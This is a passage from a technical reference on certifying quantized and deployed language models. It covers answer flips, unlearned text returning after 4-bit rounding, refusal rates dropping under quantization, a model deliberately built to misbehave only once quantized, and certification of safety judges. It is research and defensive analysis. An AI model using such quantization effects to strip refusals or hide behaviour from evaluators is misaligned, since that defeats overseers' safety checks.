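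But the number of changed choices doesn't determine their consequences. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B in two ways that gave the same divergence on the mathematics problems and nearly the same number of changed tokens. One copy lost 33.3 points of accuracy, and the other gained 4.8.

### Accuracy and changed answers

Researchers long judged compressed models mainly by whether their benchmark scores held up. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama2 and Yi chat models with quantized versions and counted "flips", answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a 4-bit version of Llama2-70b chat scored 0.78 points below the original's 63.17%, but 5.65% of its answers flipped. About 3.2% went from right to wrong and about 2.4% from wrong to right, so the changes mostly canceled out in the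 score.

*Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) splits such changes in the same way. The change in accuracy equals the flip rate times 2*f* − 1, where *f* is the share of flips in the quantized model's favor. When *f* is close to one half, accuracy barely changes, no matter how many answers flip. On GSM8K, a set of math problems, quantizing Llama2-70b chat to 4 bits flipped 18.3% of its answers but raised its accuracy only from 43.3% to 44.2%.

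Dutta and colleagues explain the balance between gains and losses by the model's lower confidence in its wrong answers, which makes rounding more likely to change them. This offsets the fact that a random change always makes a right answer wrong but seldom makes a wrong answer right. On MMLU, Llama2-70b chat's preferred option led the next one by an average of 0.76 in probability when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Rounding changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a similar result for 4-bit models, which lost the most confidence in the correct answer on examples where the original was already unsure.

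Dutta and colleagues argue that average log loss can also hide changes. On Wikipedia text, the quantized models raised the probability of some tokens and lowered that of others, in a roughly symmetric pattern. To illustrate the problem, they added random noise to a model's log-probabilities. Perplexity (log loss on another scale) stayed at 5.70, but the share of tokens that matched the model's top prediction fell from 61.3% to 21.5%.

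The perplexity in this illustration probably stayed constant because Dutta and colleagues didn't rescale the probabilities when computing it. After the noise is added, the probabilities no longer add up to one, and rescaling them raises the expected log loss by exactly the expected divergence between the two models. They report a divergence of 5.67 at the highest noise level, so the perplexity should have risen enormously. Two models with equal average loss can still differ greatly, as the example with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8 shows, but adding independent random noise to a model doesn't produce such a pair.

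The evidence for flips is solid, and it affects how to read a certificate for a rounded copy. A bound on the copy's error rate may be a fairly good estimate for the original even if the two models get different questions right. However, rounding weights to 8 bits with GPTQ left nearly all answers unchanged, and flip rates on MMLU were 0.26% to 1.40% for the five chat models. Lower precision and other 8-bit methods, including some that also round the activations, caused more flips. Dutta and colleagues caution that flips are only a warning and may not lead to worse performance in use.

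### Unlearned text that returns

Changed multiple-choice answers are spread over many topics, but in one case rounding almost completely reversed a particular behavior. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported it in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. Unlearning is further training that tries to remove specific material from a model, such as private or copyrighted text, without harming its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then rounded the resulting models. At full precision, models trained with the methods designed to protect other abilities retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After rounding to 4 bits, they retained 83%.

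One of these methods shows the size of the change. Zhang and colleagues gave the model the start of a passage from the novels and scored how closely its continuation matched the real text, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Version of the model | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 99.8 | 13.0 |
| 8 bits | 99.0 | 12.4 |
| 4 bits | 85.3 | 75.6 |

After rounding to 4 bits, the model that had unlearned the novels reproduced them almost as well as a model that had never undergone unlearning. Its score on related material it was supposed to remember rose from 33.7 to 51.3, so the rounding would have looked like an improvement on a check of general quality.

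Zhang and colleagues explain this by the size of the changes. Unlearning uses low learning rates to avoid damaging the model, so each weight changes very little and can round to the same value as before unlearning. In their example, weights go up to 200, and the allowed values are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.6 apart at 8 bits. If unlearning changes a weight by 2, its rounded value always changes at 8 bits but changes only about 8% of the time at 4 bits. Consistent with this, a version of the method that makes larger changes to selected parts of the network had nearly the same score for the novels before and after 4-bit rounding (16.6 and 16.4).

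The result is a reason to be careful about behaviors that depend on small adjustments to the weights when certifying a rounded surrogate. Users rarely prompt a model with the opening of a passage from one of these novels, so a test of average agreement could easily miss the difference. Further training to make a model refuse dangerous requests may also involve small changes to the weights, which raises the question of whether refusals survive rounding.

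### Refusals before and after quantization

The evidence on refusals is mixed. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) studied 51 combinations of model and numerical format, from six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, a standard measure of text quality fell by less than 2 points or improved, while the refusal rate on harmful requests dropped by 12 to 68 points. The refusal rate dropped most in a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points.

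Seven of the nine came from the 11 versions rounded to 4 bits with GPTQ or AWQ, a similar method. None of the versions in the Q8_0, Q6_K and Q5_K_M formats (about 8, 6 and 5 bits) changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points, as scored by a language model. Neither did any of the six versions in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format, although Kadadekar's full set of safety checks rejected one of them.

The exact sizes of the drops are uncertain because no humans labeled the replies, and the judge's labels give smaller drops than the main refusal measure. By the judge's labels, the largest drops were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. One of the nine cases, a 3-bit version, dropped 13.6 points on the main measure, but no model in that format changed by more than 8.2 points by the judge's labels. Such differences are too small to explain the very large drops, but those are concentrated in small models and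 may not be typical of larger ones.

Kaya used a stricter design, registering the main tests and decision rules in advance. The study compared Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with quantized copies on the same prompts. In one test, the model continued from the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request. In the other, it received a prompt written to get around its refusals, with no preset opening for its reply. A language model judged whether each reply complied with the prompt.

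With simple 4-bit rounding, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful continuations for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B didn't change in this test, but in the other test its compliance fell from 45.0% of prompts to 34.8%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harmful ones. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

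The change in average log loss was no guide to these shifts:

| Model and test | Format | Change in log loss (nats per token) | Change in compliance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, forced beginning | 8 bits | 0.000 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, forced beginning | 4 bits | +0.144 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, forced beginning | MXFP4 | +0.265 | −0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, free beginning | 8 bits | 0.000 | −1.3 |
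| Llama-3.2-3B, free beginning | 4 bits | +0.038 | −10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, free beginning | MXFP4 | +0.069 | −16.0 |

MXFP4, another 4-bit format, raised Qwen2.5-3B's log loss the most but left its behavior in this test unchanged. Llama-3.2-3B's log loss rose much less than Qwen2.5-3B's, but its behavior changed far more. Log loss was measured on the original model's own replies to harmless prompts, which is close to the kind of average that a certificate would cover.

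The 8-bit rows also show how loose a disagreement bound can be. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge's label changed for 9.6% of prompts, so a bound based on counting disagreements would allow a shift of at least 9.6 points. The actual shift was 0.7 points, because changes toward and away from compliance nearly canceled. At 4 bits, the label changed for 18% of prompts and the shift was 6.2 points. Comparing the two models' rates on the same prompts is much more informative than counting how often they differ, but it requires a label for every reply and measures one behavior at a time. It is also imprecise with a few hundred prompts. The 95% interval for the 6.2-point shift runs from 2.8 to 9.8, and a smaller set of human labels, all by Kaya, gives a shift of 19.4 points with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4.

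Whether 4-bit rounding makes a model refuse more or less often depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors, which no measure of their overall size can capture. When Kaya shuffled the errors among the weights or replaced them with random errors of the same size, compliance moved by up to several points in either direction, but the average change was close to zero. When Kaya instead scaled the real errors up or down, the shift in compliance grew or shrank roughly in proportion, and reversing the errors' signs reversed the shift. Half of the real error was enough to lower Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 5.8 points, with its likelihood almost unchanged.

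Measurements inside the network haven't removed the need to test behavior directly either. Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's internal activations. In Kadadekar's quantized models, this direction stayed almost the same (cosine similarity above 0.97), even in those that had largely stopped refusing. Kaya found that the rounding error pushed activations along this direction, but this also happened in versions whose behavior hadn't changed.

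These studies cover small models, and both include cases in which little changed. In Kaya's tests, no 8-bit copy shifted significantly, and neither did the Q4_K_M versions of the two models that had shifted under simple 4-bit rounding. Experience with ordinary models suggests that rounding one conservatively will probably keep its refusal rate within a few points. But a developer can build a model to behave well at full precision and badly once quantized.

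## The system actually served, and when it can be the certified one

A certificate computed from a checkpoint (a file of weights) covers the function that a particular program computes from those weights. A company that serves the model makes many further choices, some of which change this function, while others change its inputs or what happens to its outputs. Calculations without a named source were done for this reference.

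### What separates a checkpoint from a deployed system

Activations are the intermediate results that pass between layers. The attention cache stores vectors called keys and values, which the model computes once for each token and reuses when it predicts later ones. Companies often round the activations and the cached vectors to save memory and time.

| Difference | What it changes | Does the checkpoint's certificate still apply? |
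|---|---|---|
| Chat fine-tuning | The weights | No |
| Activation precision | Rounding of intermediate results | Only if the auditor measured the loss with the same rounding |
| Cache precision | Rounding of stored keys and values | Only if the auditor measured the loss with the same rounding |
| Sampling rule | How the system picks each token | Yes for the model's probabilities, no for the text |
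| System prompt | The text before the user's message | No, because the contexts are different |
| Filters | Which replies users see | Yes for the model, no for what users see |
| Tools | Outside text enters the context | No, because the contexts are different |

The sampling rule often includes a temperature, which makes the probabilities more or less extreme before the system draws a token. Temperature doesn't change how the tokens rank by probability, so a bound on top-1 error still holds. It does change the log loss, so a bound on the log loss before temperature is applied no longer holds for the probabilities the system draws from.

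Whether a certificate still holds after a filter is added depends on what it certifies. A filter that replaces some replies with a harmless refusal cannot make an unwanted reply more common, so a certified limit on the rate of that reply would still hold, but a certified rate of correct answers would not, because the filter may block some correct answers.

Most of these differences don't rule out a certificate for the whole system. The compression bound applies to any function that a decoder can rebuild, and the decoder can include the number formats, the system prompt and the filter. These components add no bits if the company chose them before seeing the sample. Otherwise the code has to record the choice, a rule that Lamb and colleagues apply to prompts. The auditor then measures the complete system's loss on inputs like those users send. Matching users' inputs is probably the hardest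 condition to meet, and a corpus of web pages doesn't meet it for a chatbot.

### Bounds for chat models

Lotfi and colleagues also computed token-level bounds for rounded chat versions of LLaMA2, using the same corpus (Amber) as for the base models. The table gives the bounds on log loss in bits per token, first for the base model and then for the chat version.

| Model | 2 bits per weight | 3 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
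|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28; 4.54 | 4.35; 4.65 | 4.49; 4.83 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52; 4.77 | 4.76; 5.06 | 4.96; 5.27 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14; 6.40 | 6.77; 7.08 | 7.33; 7.68 |

The chat version has the looser bound in all nine comparisons, by 0.25 to 0.35 bits. Its bound on top-1 error is also higher every time, by about 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for dialogue hurts generalization on next-token prediction.

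The two versions of a model have the same number of weights and nearly the same code length, so their penalties are nearly equal. The difference must come almost entirely from the loss on the sampled text, which means the chat models predict web pages, code and papers worse than the base models do.

This doesn't show that the chat models overfit, which would appear as a gap between their performance on training data and on new data, or that they are worse at conversation. Developers fine-tune chat models to give replies that people prefer, and those replies may differ from typical web text. The chat versions might well have better bounds for conversations, but computing those bounds would require a sample of conversations.

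The difference between base and chat models also grows with precision, from an average of 0.26 bits at 2 bits per weight to 0.33 at 4. Coarse rounding may undo some of fine-tuning's changes, as it did with unlearning, although the bounds alone can't establish this.

### One checkpoint, several functions

Activation and cache formats change a model's outputs without changing its weights. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) ran one GPT-2 checkpoint with five cache formats on 64 Wikipedia passages, each with 1,008 tokens of context followed by 16 predictions.

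| Cache format | Memory (MiB) | Log loss (nats per token) | Predictions matching the 16-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit keys and values | 36.0 | 3.2137 | 100% |
| 8-bit keys and values | 19.1 | 3.2135 | 99.2% |
| 8-bit keys, 4-bit values | 14.6 | 3.2139 | 95.8% |
| 4-bit keys, 8-bit values | 14.6 | 3.2966 | 85.1% |
| 4-bit keys and values | 10.1 | 3.2868 | 84.4% |

With 8-bit keys and 4-bit values, the log loss rose by only 0.0002 nats, but 4.2% of the predictions changed. With 4-bit keys and values, nearly one prediction in six changed, although the weights were byte-for-byte identical. The sample of 1,024 predictions is too small to measure the finer differences reliably. Eamaz and Soltanalian also found that giving keys the higher precision worked better in Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2.

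One objection to a bound based on the weight code is that it gives the same complexity to deployments that differ only in cache format. The bound is still valid. An auditor can measure the loss with the cache format that the company will use, and recording one of five formats takes only 3 bits. The certificate fails if the company serves the model with a different format from the one the auditor measured.

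### Pooling implementations with the same loss

The Behavioral Capacity Certificates method lowers the penalty when many implementations behave alike. An implementation is a complete specification of the model, including its weights, scaling factors, and rules for rounding activations and the cache. An ordinary compression bound bases the penalty on the description length of one implementation. This method instead uses the combined prior probability of all implementations that have the same loss on every input in a declared set.

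Their simplest example has three implementations, each with a prior probability of 1/3 and different weights:

- The first has weights (−1, −1, +1).
- The second has weights (−1, +1, +1).
- The third has weights (+1, −1, +1).

Suppose the first two implementations have the same loss on every input and the third does not. Describing the first implementation takes −ln(1/3) = ln 3 nats. Describing the loss it shares with the second takes −ln(2/3) = ln(3/2) nats, because their combined prior probability is 2/3. The difference is ln 2 nats, or one bit.

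This is allowed because the proof of the basic compression bound adds up the chance of a misleading sample over all models. If two implementations have the same loss on every input, the same samples are misleading for both, so the proof can count this chance once for both.

In general, let ν(*e*) be the prior probability of implementation *e*, and let *g* be a loss function scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With *m* independent data points, the bound is

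$$R(g) \le \mathrm{kl}^{-1}\left(\hat R(g),\ \frac{K(g)+\ln 1/\delta}{m}\right), \qquad K(g) = -\ln \sum_{e\,:\,g_e = g} \nu(e)$$

where kl<sup>−1</sup> is the same upper limit as in the transfer bounds of Bazinet and colleagues. An auditor doesn't have to find every implementation with the same loss. Finding only some of them gives a higher *K*, and the bound remains valid.

"Behavior" here means the loss, not the output. If the loss only records whether an answer is right, two implementations that give different wrong answers count as behaving the same, even if one answer is harmless and the other is dangerous.

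Eamaz and Soltanalian checked the idea exhaustively on networks small enough to enumerate, with nine weights and 125 possible inputs. With ternary weights and either 4-bit or 8-bit activations, there are 39,366 implementations, so describing one takes 15.3 bits. Ten of them made the same predictions on every input, which lowered the description length to 11.9 bits.

They also certified complete four-layer language models with 4-bit weights. Pooling saved between 1,441 and 3,206 bits and lowered the bounds on smoothed log loss by 0.014 to 0.031 bits per token, in one case from 0.633 to 0.602. The 530,000 data points are text prefixes drawn at random from a fixed collection, so the bounds apply to that collection, not to new text.

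### Limiting the damage from a cheaper version

A company may trust a full-precision model and want to serve a cheaper version of it. Eamaz and Soltanalian limit the loss that the change adds. Let *f*<sub>0</sub> be the reference model, *f*<sub>e</sub> the version to be served and Δ the range of the loss. The damage on an input is

$$d_e(x) = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \ell(f_e,x)-\ell(f_0,x)\right)}{\Delta}$$

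and with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(f_e) - R(f_0) \le \Delta\,\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\left(\hat d_e,\ \frac{K_d+\ln 1/\delta}{m}\right)$$

where *d̂*<sub>e</sub> is the average damage on the sample and *K*<sub>d</sub> is the cost of describing the damage function. The inequality holds for all candidate versions at once, so the company can pick the cheapest one whose certified damage is acceptable.

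Suppose the company chooses among 1,024 settings and measures the damage on 10,000 fresh documents. With GPT-2's vocabulary and α = 0.01, the smoothed log loss has a range of 22.2 bits. If the average damage is 0.11 bits per token, the certified limit at 95% confidence is about 0.20 bits per token.

When answers are scored as right or wrong, the damage is the share of inputs that the reference gets right and the new version gets wrong. It ignores inputs on which the new version is better, so it doesn't penalize improvements, whereas a bound that counts disagreements does. But measuring damage requires labels, and the reference must not have trained on the sample. The bound also doesn't limit the reference's own loss. The same labeled sample could certify the served version directly, so the damage bound is mainly useful for controlling how much damage a change does.

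### Independent probes

Auditors can rarely check that two implementations have the same loss on every possible input. They can more easily find a group of implementations that all agree on a sample *S*. But the members may disagree elsewhere, so Eamaz and Soltanalian test them on *n* fresh inputs, which they call probes. If the group has a combined prior probability of μ, the bound for the served implementation *e*<sub>0</sub> is

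$$R(e_0) \le \mathrm{kl}^{-1}\left(\hat d_Z,\ \frac{\ln 1/\eta}{n}\right) + \mathrm{kl}^{-1}\left(\hat R(e_0),\ \frac{\ln 1/\mu+\ln (2\sqrt m/\delta)}{m}\right)$$

The first term limits the average difference in loss between the served implementation and a random member of the group, using the difference *d̂*<sub>Z</sub> that the auditor measures on the probes. The second term certifies the random member. The auditor must choose the group before seeing the probes. The bound fails with probability at most δ + η.

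Pooling lowers the bound only if it saves more than the first term adds. If it saves one percentage point of the loss range, 299 probes without any disagreement are enough at η = 0.05. If it saves a tenth of a point, 2,995 are needed. For next-token prediction, the same probes could also be used to test the model directly.

### Results for GPT-2, OLMoE and SmolLM2

For larger models, Eamaz and Soltanalian looked for sets of weights in the output layer that could change in any combination without affecting the predictions. They calculated how far the permitted changes could move each token's score. For example, if the top token leads another by 1.0, changes to its weights can lower its score by at most 0.3, and changes to the other token's weights can raise that token's score by at most 0.5, then no combination can reverse their order. If this holds for every competing token and every declared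 input, all combinations are safe and nobody has to test them one by one.

In a version of GPT-2 with binary weights in its output layer, 50,623 weights could flip sign in any combination without changing any prediction in 23,735 contexts. All of these flips remained safe with 8-bit keys and values, meaning that they caused no prediction changes beyond those the cache format had already caused. Only 38,783 were safe for all five cache formats tested.

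OLMoE-1B-7B and SmolLM2-1.7B are more recent models, and the declared inputs were too few to stand for all text. Eamaz and Soltanalian therefore used 8,192 fresh prefixes to limit how often any permitted combination of changes would alter a prediction:

| Model | Weights allowed to change | 8-bit keys and values | 8-bit keys, 4-bit values |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 27,550 | 0.217% | 0.260% |
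| SmolLM2-1.7B | 21,874 | 0.121% | 0.292% |

For SmolLM2, with a limit of 1% on changed continuations, the method certified 32,768 carefully selected weights, compared with only 1,024 when weights were chosen by their effect on activations.

These results bound how much sign flips and pruning can change the system. They don't bound the error rate of OLMoE or SmolLM2, or the effect of rounding the cache. In the OLMoE experiment, the check covered only eight prediction steps after each prefix, whereas a chatbot's reply can have hundreds of tokens. The guarantee could still be useful because pruning sets weights to zero and memory faults can change them unexpectedly, though few companies would flip signs on purpose.

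Pooling hardly improves a bound on the loss of a model with 7 billion weights. The freedom to choose 27,550 signs saves 27,550 bits, about one part in a million of the 28 billion bits needed to code the weights at 4 bits each. Pooling helped the four-layer models because their codes were much shorter.

The saving is also a poor guide to prediction quality. Eamaz and Soltanalian certified a saving of 600 bits for the GPT-2 checkpoint with 4-bit cached keys and values and 398 bits with 8-bit ones, although the model predicted text better with the 8-bit cache. They acknowledge that ranking caches by saving need not rank them by prediction quality.

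### Serving the quantized model

A developer can remove the difference between surrogate and target by releasing a rounded model as the official version. OpenAI did so in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which store most of their weights in MXFP4 at about 4.25 bits each. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 with 4-bit integers in its expert layers, which hold most of its roughly one trillion weights. Both companies accounted for the rounding in the last stage of training, so the low-bit weights are the finished model.

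Training with rounding, called quantization-aware training, may also make a model more tolerant of small changes. Eamaz and Soltanalian found that in small networks trained this way, on average 86% of the single-weight changes they considered had almost no effect on the loss, compared with 3.2% in networks rounded only after training.

A low-bit release makes the certified object the served one, but the certificate can still be weak. The table shows the penalty on top-1 error for three model sizes, assuming that every weight takes the stated number of bits:

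| Model size | 1.2 trillion sample tokens | 15 trillion sample tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 21 billion weights at 4.25 bits (gpt-oss-20b) | 16 points | 4.5 points |
| 117 billion weights at 4.25 bits (gpt-oss-120b) | 38 points | 11 points |
| 1 trillion weights at 4 bits (Kimi K2 Thinking) | over 100 points | 30 points |

All three models activate only a small part of their weights for each token, but the code has to describe every weight. A sample of Amber's size would give no informative bound for the largest model.

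As with the 2-bit LLaMA2 checkpoints, a top-1 certificate for the released weights would cover a service's predictions in the sampled contexts if the service uses the same activation and cache formats as the auditor. Companies that host open models choose these formats themselves, and some also convert the weights to other formats. The released models are also chat models, so their error on web text would be a poor measure of the quality of their answers.

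A certificate for log loss would still cover smoothed probabilities, which mix the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over tokens. For gpt-oss-120b and 15 trillion tokens, the formula from *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* gives the uniform distribution a weight of about 2.2%. A 100-token text drawn from the certified probabilities would contain at least one token from the uniform distribution about 90% of the time, so we could infer little from the certificate about the text the service produces.

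### Certifying a chosen prompt

A company can also serve the same system it certifies if it leaves a pretrained model unchanged and certifies only a small addition to it, because the pretrained weights then add nothing to the code length. The loss can be the share of wrong answers on the actual task, which removes the need for a further premise connecting log loss to the behavior of interest.

The smallest addition is a prompt. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, certified prompts that ask Gemini 2.0 Flash whether an online comment is hate speech. Their prior was the probability a language model assigns to the prompt's text, so short, natural prompts add little to the bound. They also conditioned the language model used for the prior on a sentence saying that the prompt would be for detecting hate speech, which made suitable prompts more probable.

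A search for the prompt with the lowest bound found "Is this hate speech?", which takes about 25 bits to encode. Its certified error was 46.8% at 90% confidence, while its training error was 13.1% and its test error was 11.2%. A search for the most accurate prompt found a much longer one that takes about 120 bits. Its training error was lower, at 8.7%, but its bound was vacuous and its test error was 14.1%. The bound might favor prompts that generalize, although the confidence intervals for the test errors overlap.

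Madras and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may not be low enough to be useful. If more than 53.2% of comments belong to one class, a classifier that always predicts that class would beat the bound. The sample size is also unclear. They say the search tested no prompt on more than 160 examples, but with 160 examples their formula gives a bound of about 61%. It gives 46.8% with about 255 examples, which is within the range of 150 to 300 that they mention elsewhere.

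For comparison, a direct test on 160 fresh examples with an error rate of 11.2% would certify an error of at most 20% at the same confidence. The advantage of the prompt bound is that the search can use all the labeled examples.

A company could deploy this exact prompt and model. But the certificate depends on Google continuing to serve the model with the same weights, number formats and system instructions, which a customer can't easily check. It also depends on Google not having trained Gemini on the certification examples, which come from a public dataset.

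### Certifying an adapter trained with rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes answers to problems, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, certified the average reward of a model trained this way. Their base model, Qwen3.5-4B, has about 4 billion parameters.

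The answers are random because the model samples its tokens, which complicates the proof. Zhu and colleagues handle this by separating the random numbers from the model. For each token in the vocabulary, they add a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the token's log-probability, then pick the token with the highest total. This picks each token with exactly its original probability. Once the random numbers are fixed, the prompt and the adapter fully determine the answer. The bound has one penalty for the limited number of random draws and another for the limited number of prompts.

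With 500,000 prompts, keeping the second penalty near 10 percentage points requires a code of about 2 kilobytes. Zhu and colleagues reached this size in three steps:

1. They trained a teacher with reinforcement learning and no limit on the size of its code.
2. They trained a student to imitate the teacher on the student's own answers. The student was the frozen base model with a very small adapter.
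3. They rounded every value in the adapter to one of five levels.

The experiments covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries. The first three tasks had between 439,000 and 505,000 prompts, and the last had 2.5 million. Rewards were 0 or 1, except that an unreadable database query scored −1. The bounds were computed at 95% confidence from 14,096 of the training prompts and 64 sets of random numbers.

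The certified reward was within 6% to 11% of the student's reward on the training prompts. It was 9% to 51% above the reward of the base model before training, so in at least some of the tasks, most of the improvement from training was provably not memorization. Training the small adapter with rewards, without a teacher, lowered the bound by about 15% on average. The smallest standard LoRA adapter had a vacuous bound at every level of rounding.

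Unlike the next-token certificates, this certificate covers whole sampled answers, including any reasoning before the final result. A company could serve the student with the same sampling rule, and the certificate would then apply to the served model on new problems from the same source. A different temperature would require a new calculation.

But the company might prefer to serve the teacher. On the three smaller tasks, the reward lost through distillation and rounding was about as large as the penalty for the number of prompts. Serving the teacher would bring back the original problem, because the certificate covers only its surrogate, the student.

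The bound also requires the base model to be independent of the training prompts. Some of the general-knowledge questions come from MMLU, which has been public since 2020, so Qwen3.5-4B's developers may have trained it on them. Zhu and colleagues limit their claims to problems from the same source in a stable environment and leave live tools and other kinds of problems to future work.

### Certifying a judge

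Lamb and colleagues certify safety classifiers, also called judges because they rate prompts or other models' replies. The smallest adapters have one number per layer, which takes 64 bits in a 32-layer model when each number is rounded to 2 bits. Storing a separate 16-bit scaling factor for every layer would add 512 bits, so their method, LoRA-GT, shares one factor across all layers, for a total of 80 bits.

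They certify two losses at 95% confidence. One is the share of wrong classifications, and the other is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the correct label. The table shows the ranges across five judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Examples | Certified error | Test error | Certified Brier score | Test Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
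| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 0.307–0.337 | 0.118–0.141 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 0.217–0.267 | 0.104–0.142 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 0.142–0.224 | 0.118–0.182 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 0.129–0.160 | 0.122–0.147 |

On BeaverTails, the certified error is at most 1.8 points above the test error. The Brier certificates for Egida, the smallest benchmark, are much weaker. All five are above 0.25, the score a judge would get by always giving a probability of one half.

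The certificate covers the frozen model with its compressed adapter (LoRA-GT), exactly as a company would run it. But a company might prefer ordinary LoRA adapters, which had lower test error on every benchmark, even though their certificates were all vacuous. On BeaverTails, judges with LoRA-GT made 2.1 to 6.7 more errors per 100 examples than judges with LoRA. On Egida, the smallest judge was wrong on 16.8% of test examples with LoRA-GT and on 8.7% with LoRA.

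A direct test can certify the more accurate judge. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model with LoRA, the test results imply an error of at most about 15% on BeaverTails and 21% on Egida, after accounting for the choice among six settings. The LoRA-GT certificates for the same model are 16.9% and 36.0%. Lamb and colleagues reply that labeled safety data are often scarce, and that their method can use all of them for training. Their concern is reasonable, but on Egida the direct test needs only 196 examples to give a better guarantee than the LoRA-GT certificate.

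A judge's certificate also depends on the model the judge monitors. Most of these benchmarks contain replies from particular models, such as Alpaca-7B for BeaverTails and Mistral-7B for Aegis. Lamb and colleagues point out that a new generator, sampling rule, system prompt or source of prompts requires a new certificate. If the adapter is already trained, recertifying it takes one pass over a labeled sample from the new source. A company that used the BeaverTails judge to monitor its own chatbot would be serving the certified judge, but the certified error rate would apply to Alpaca-7B's replies, not the chatbot's.
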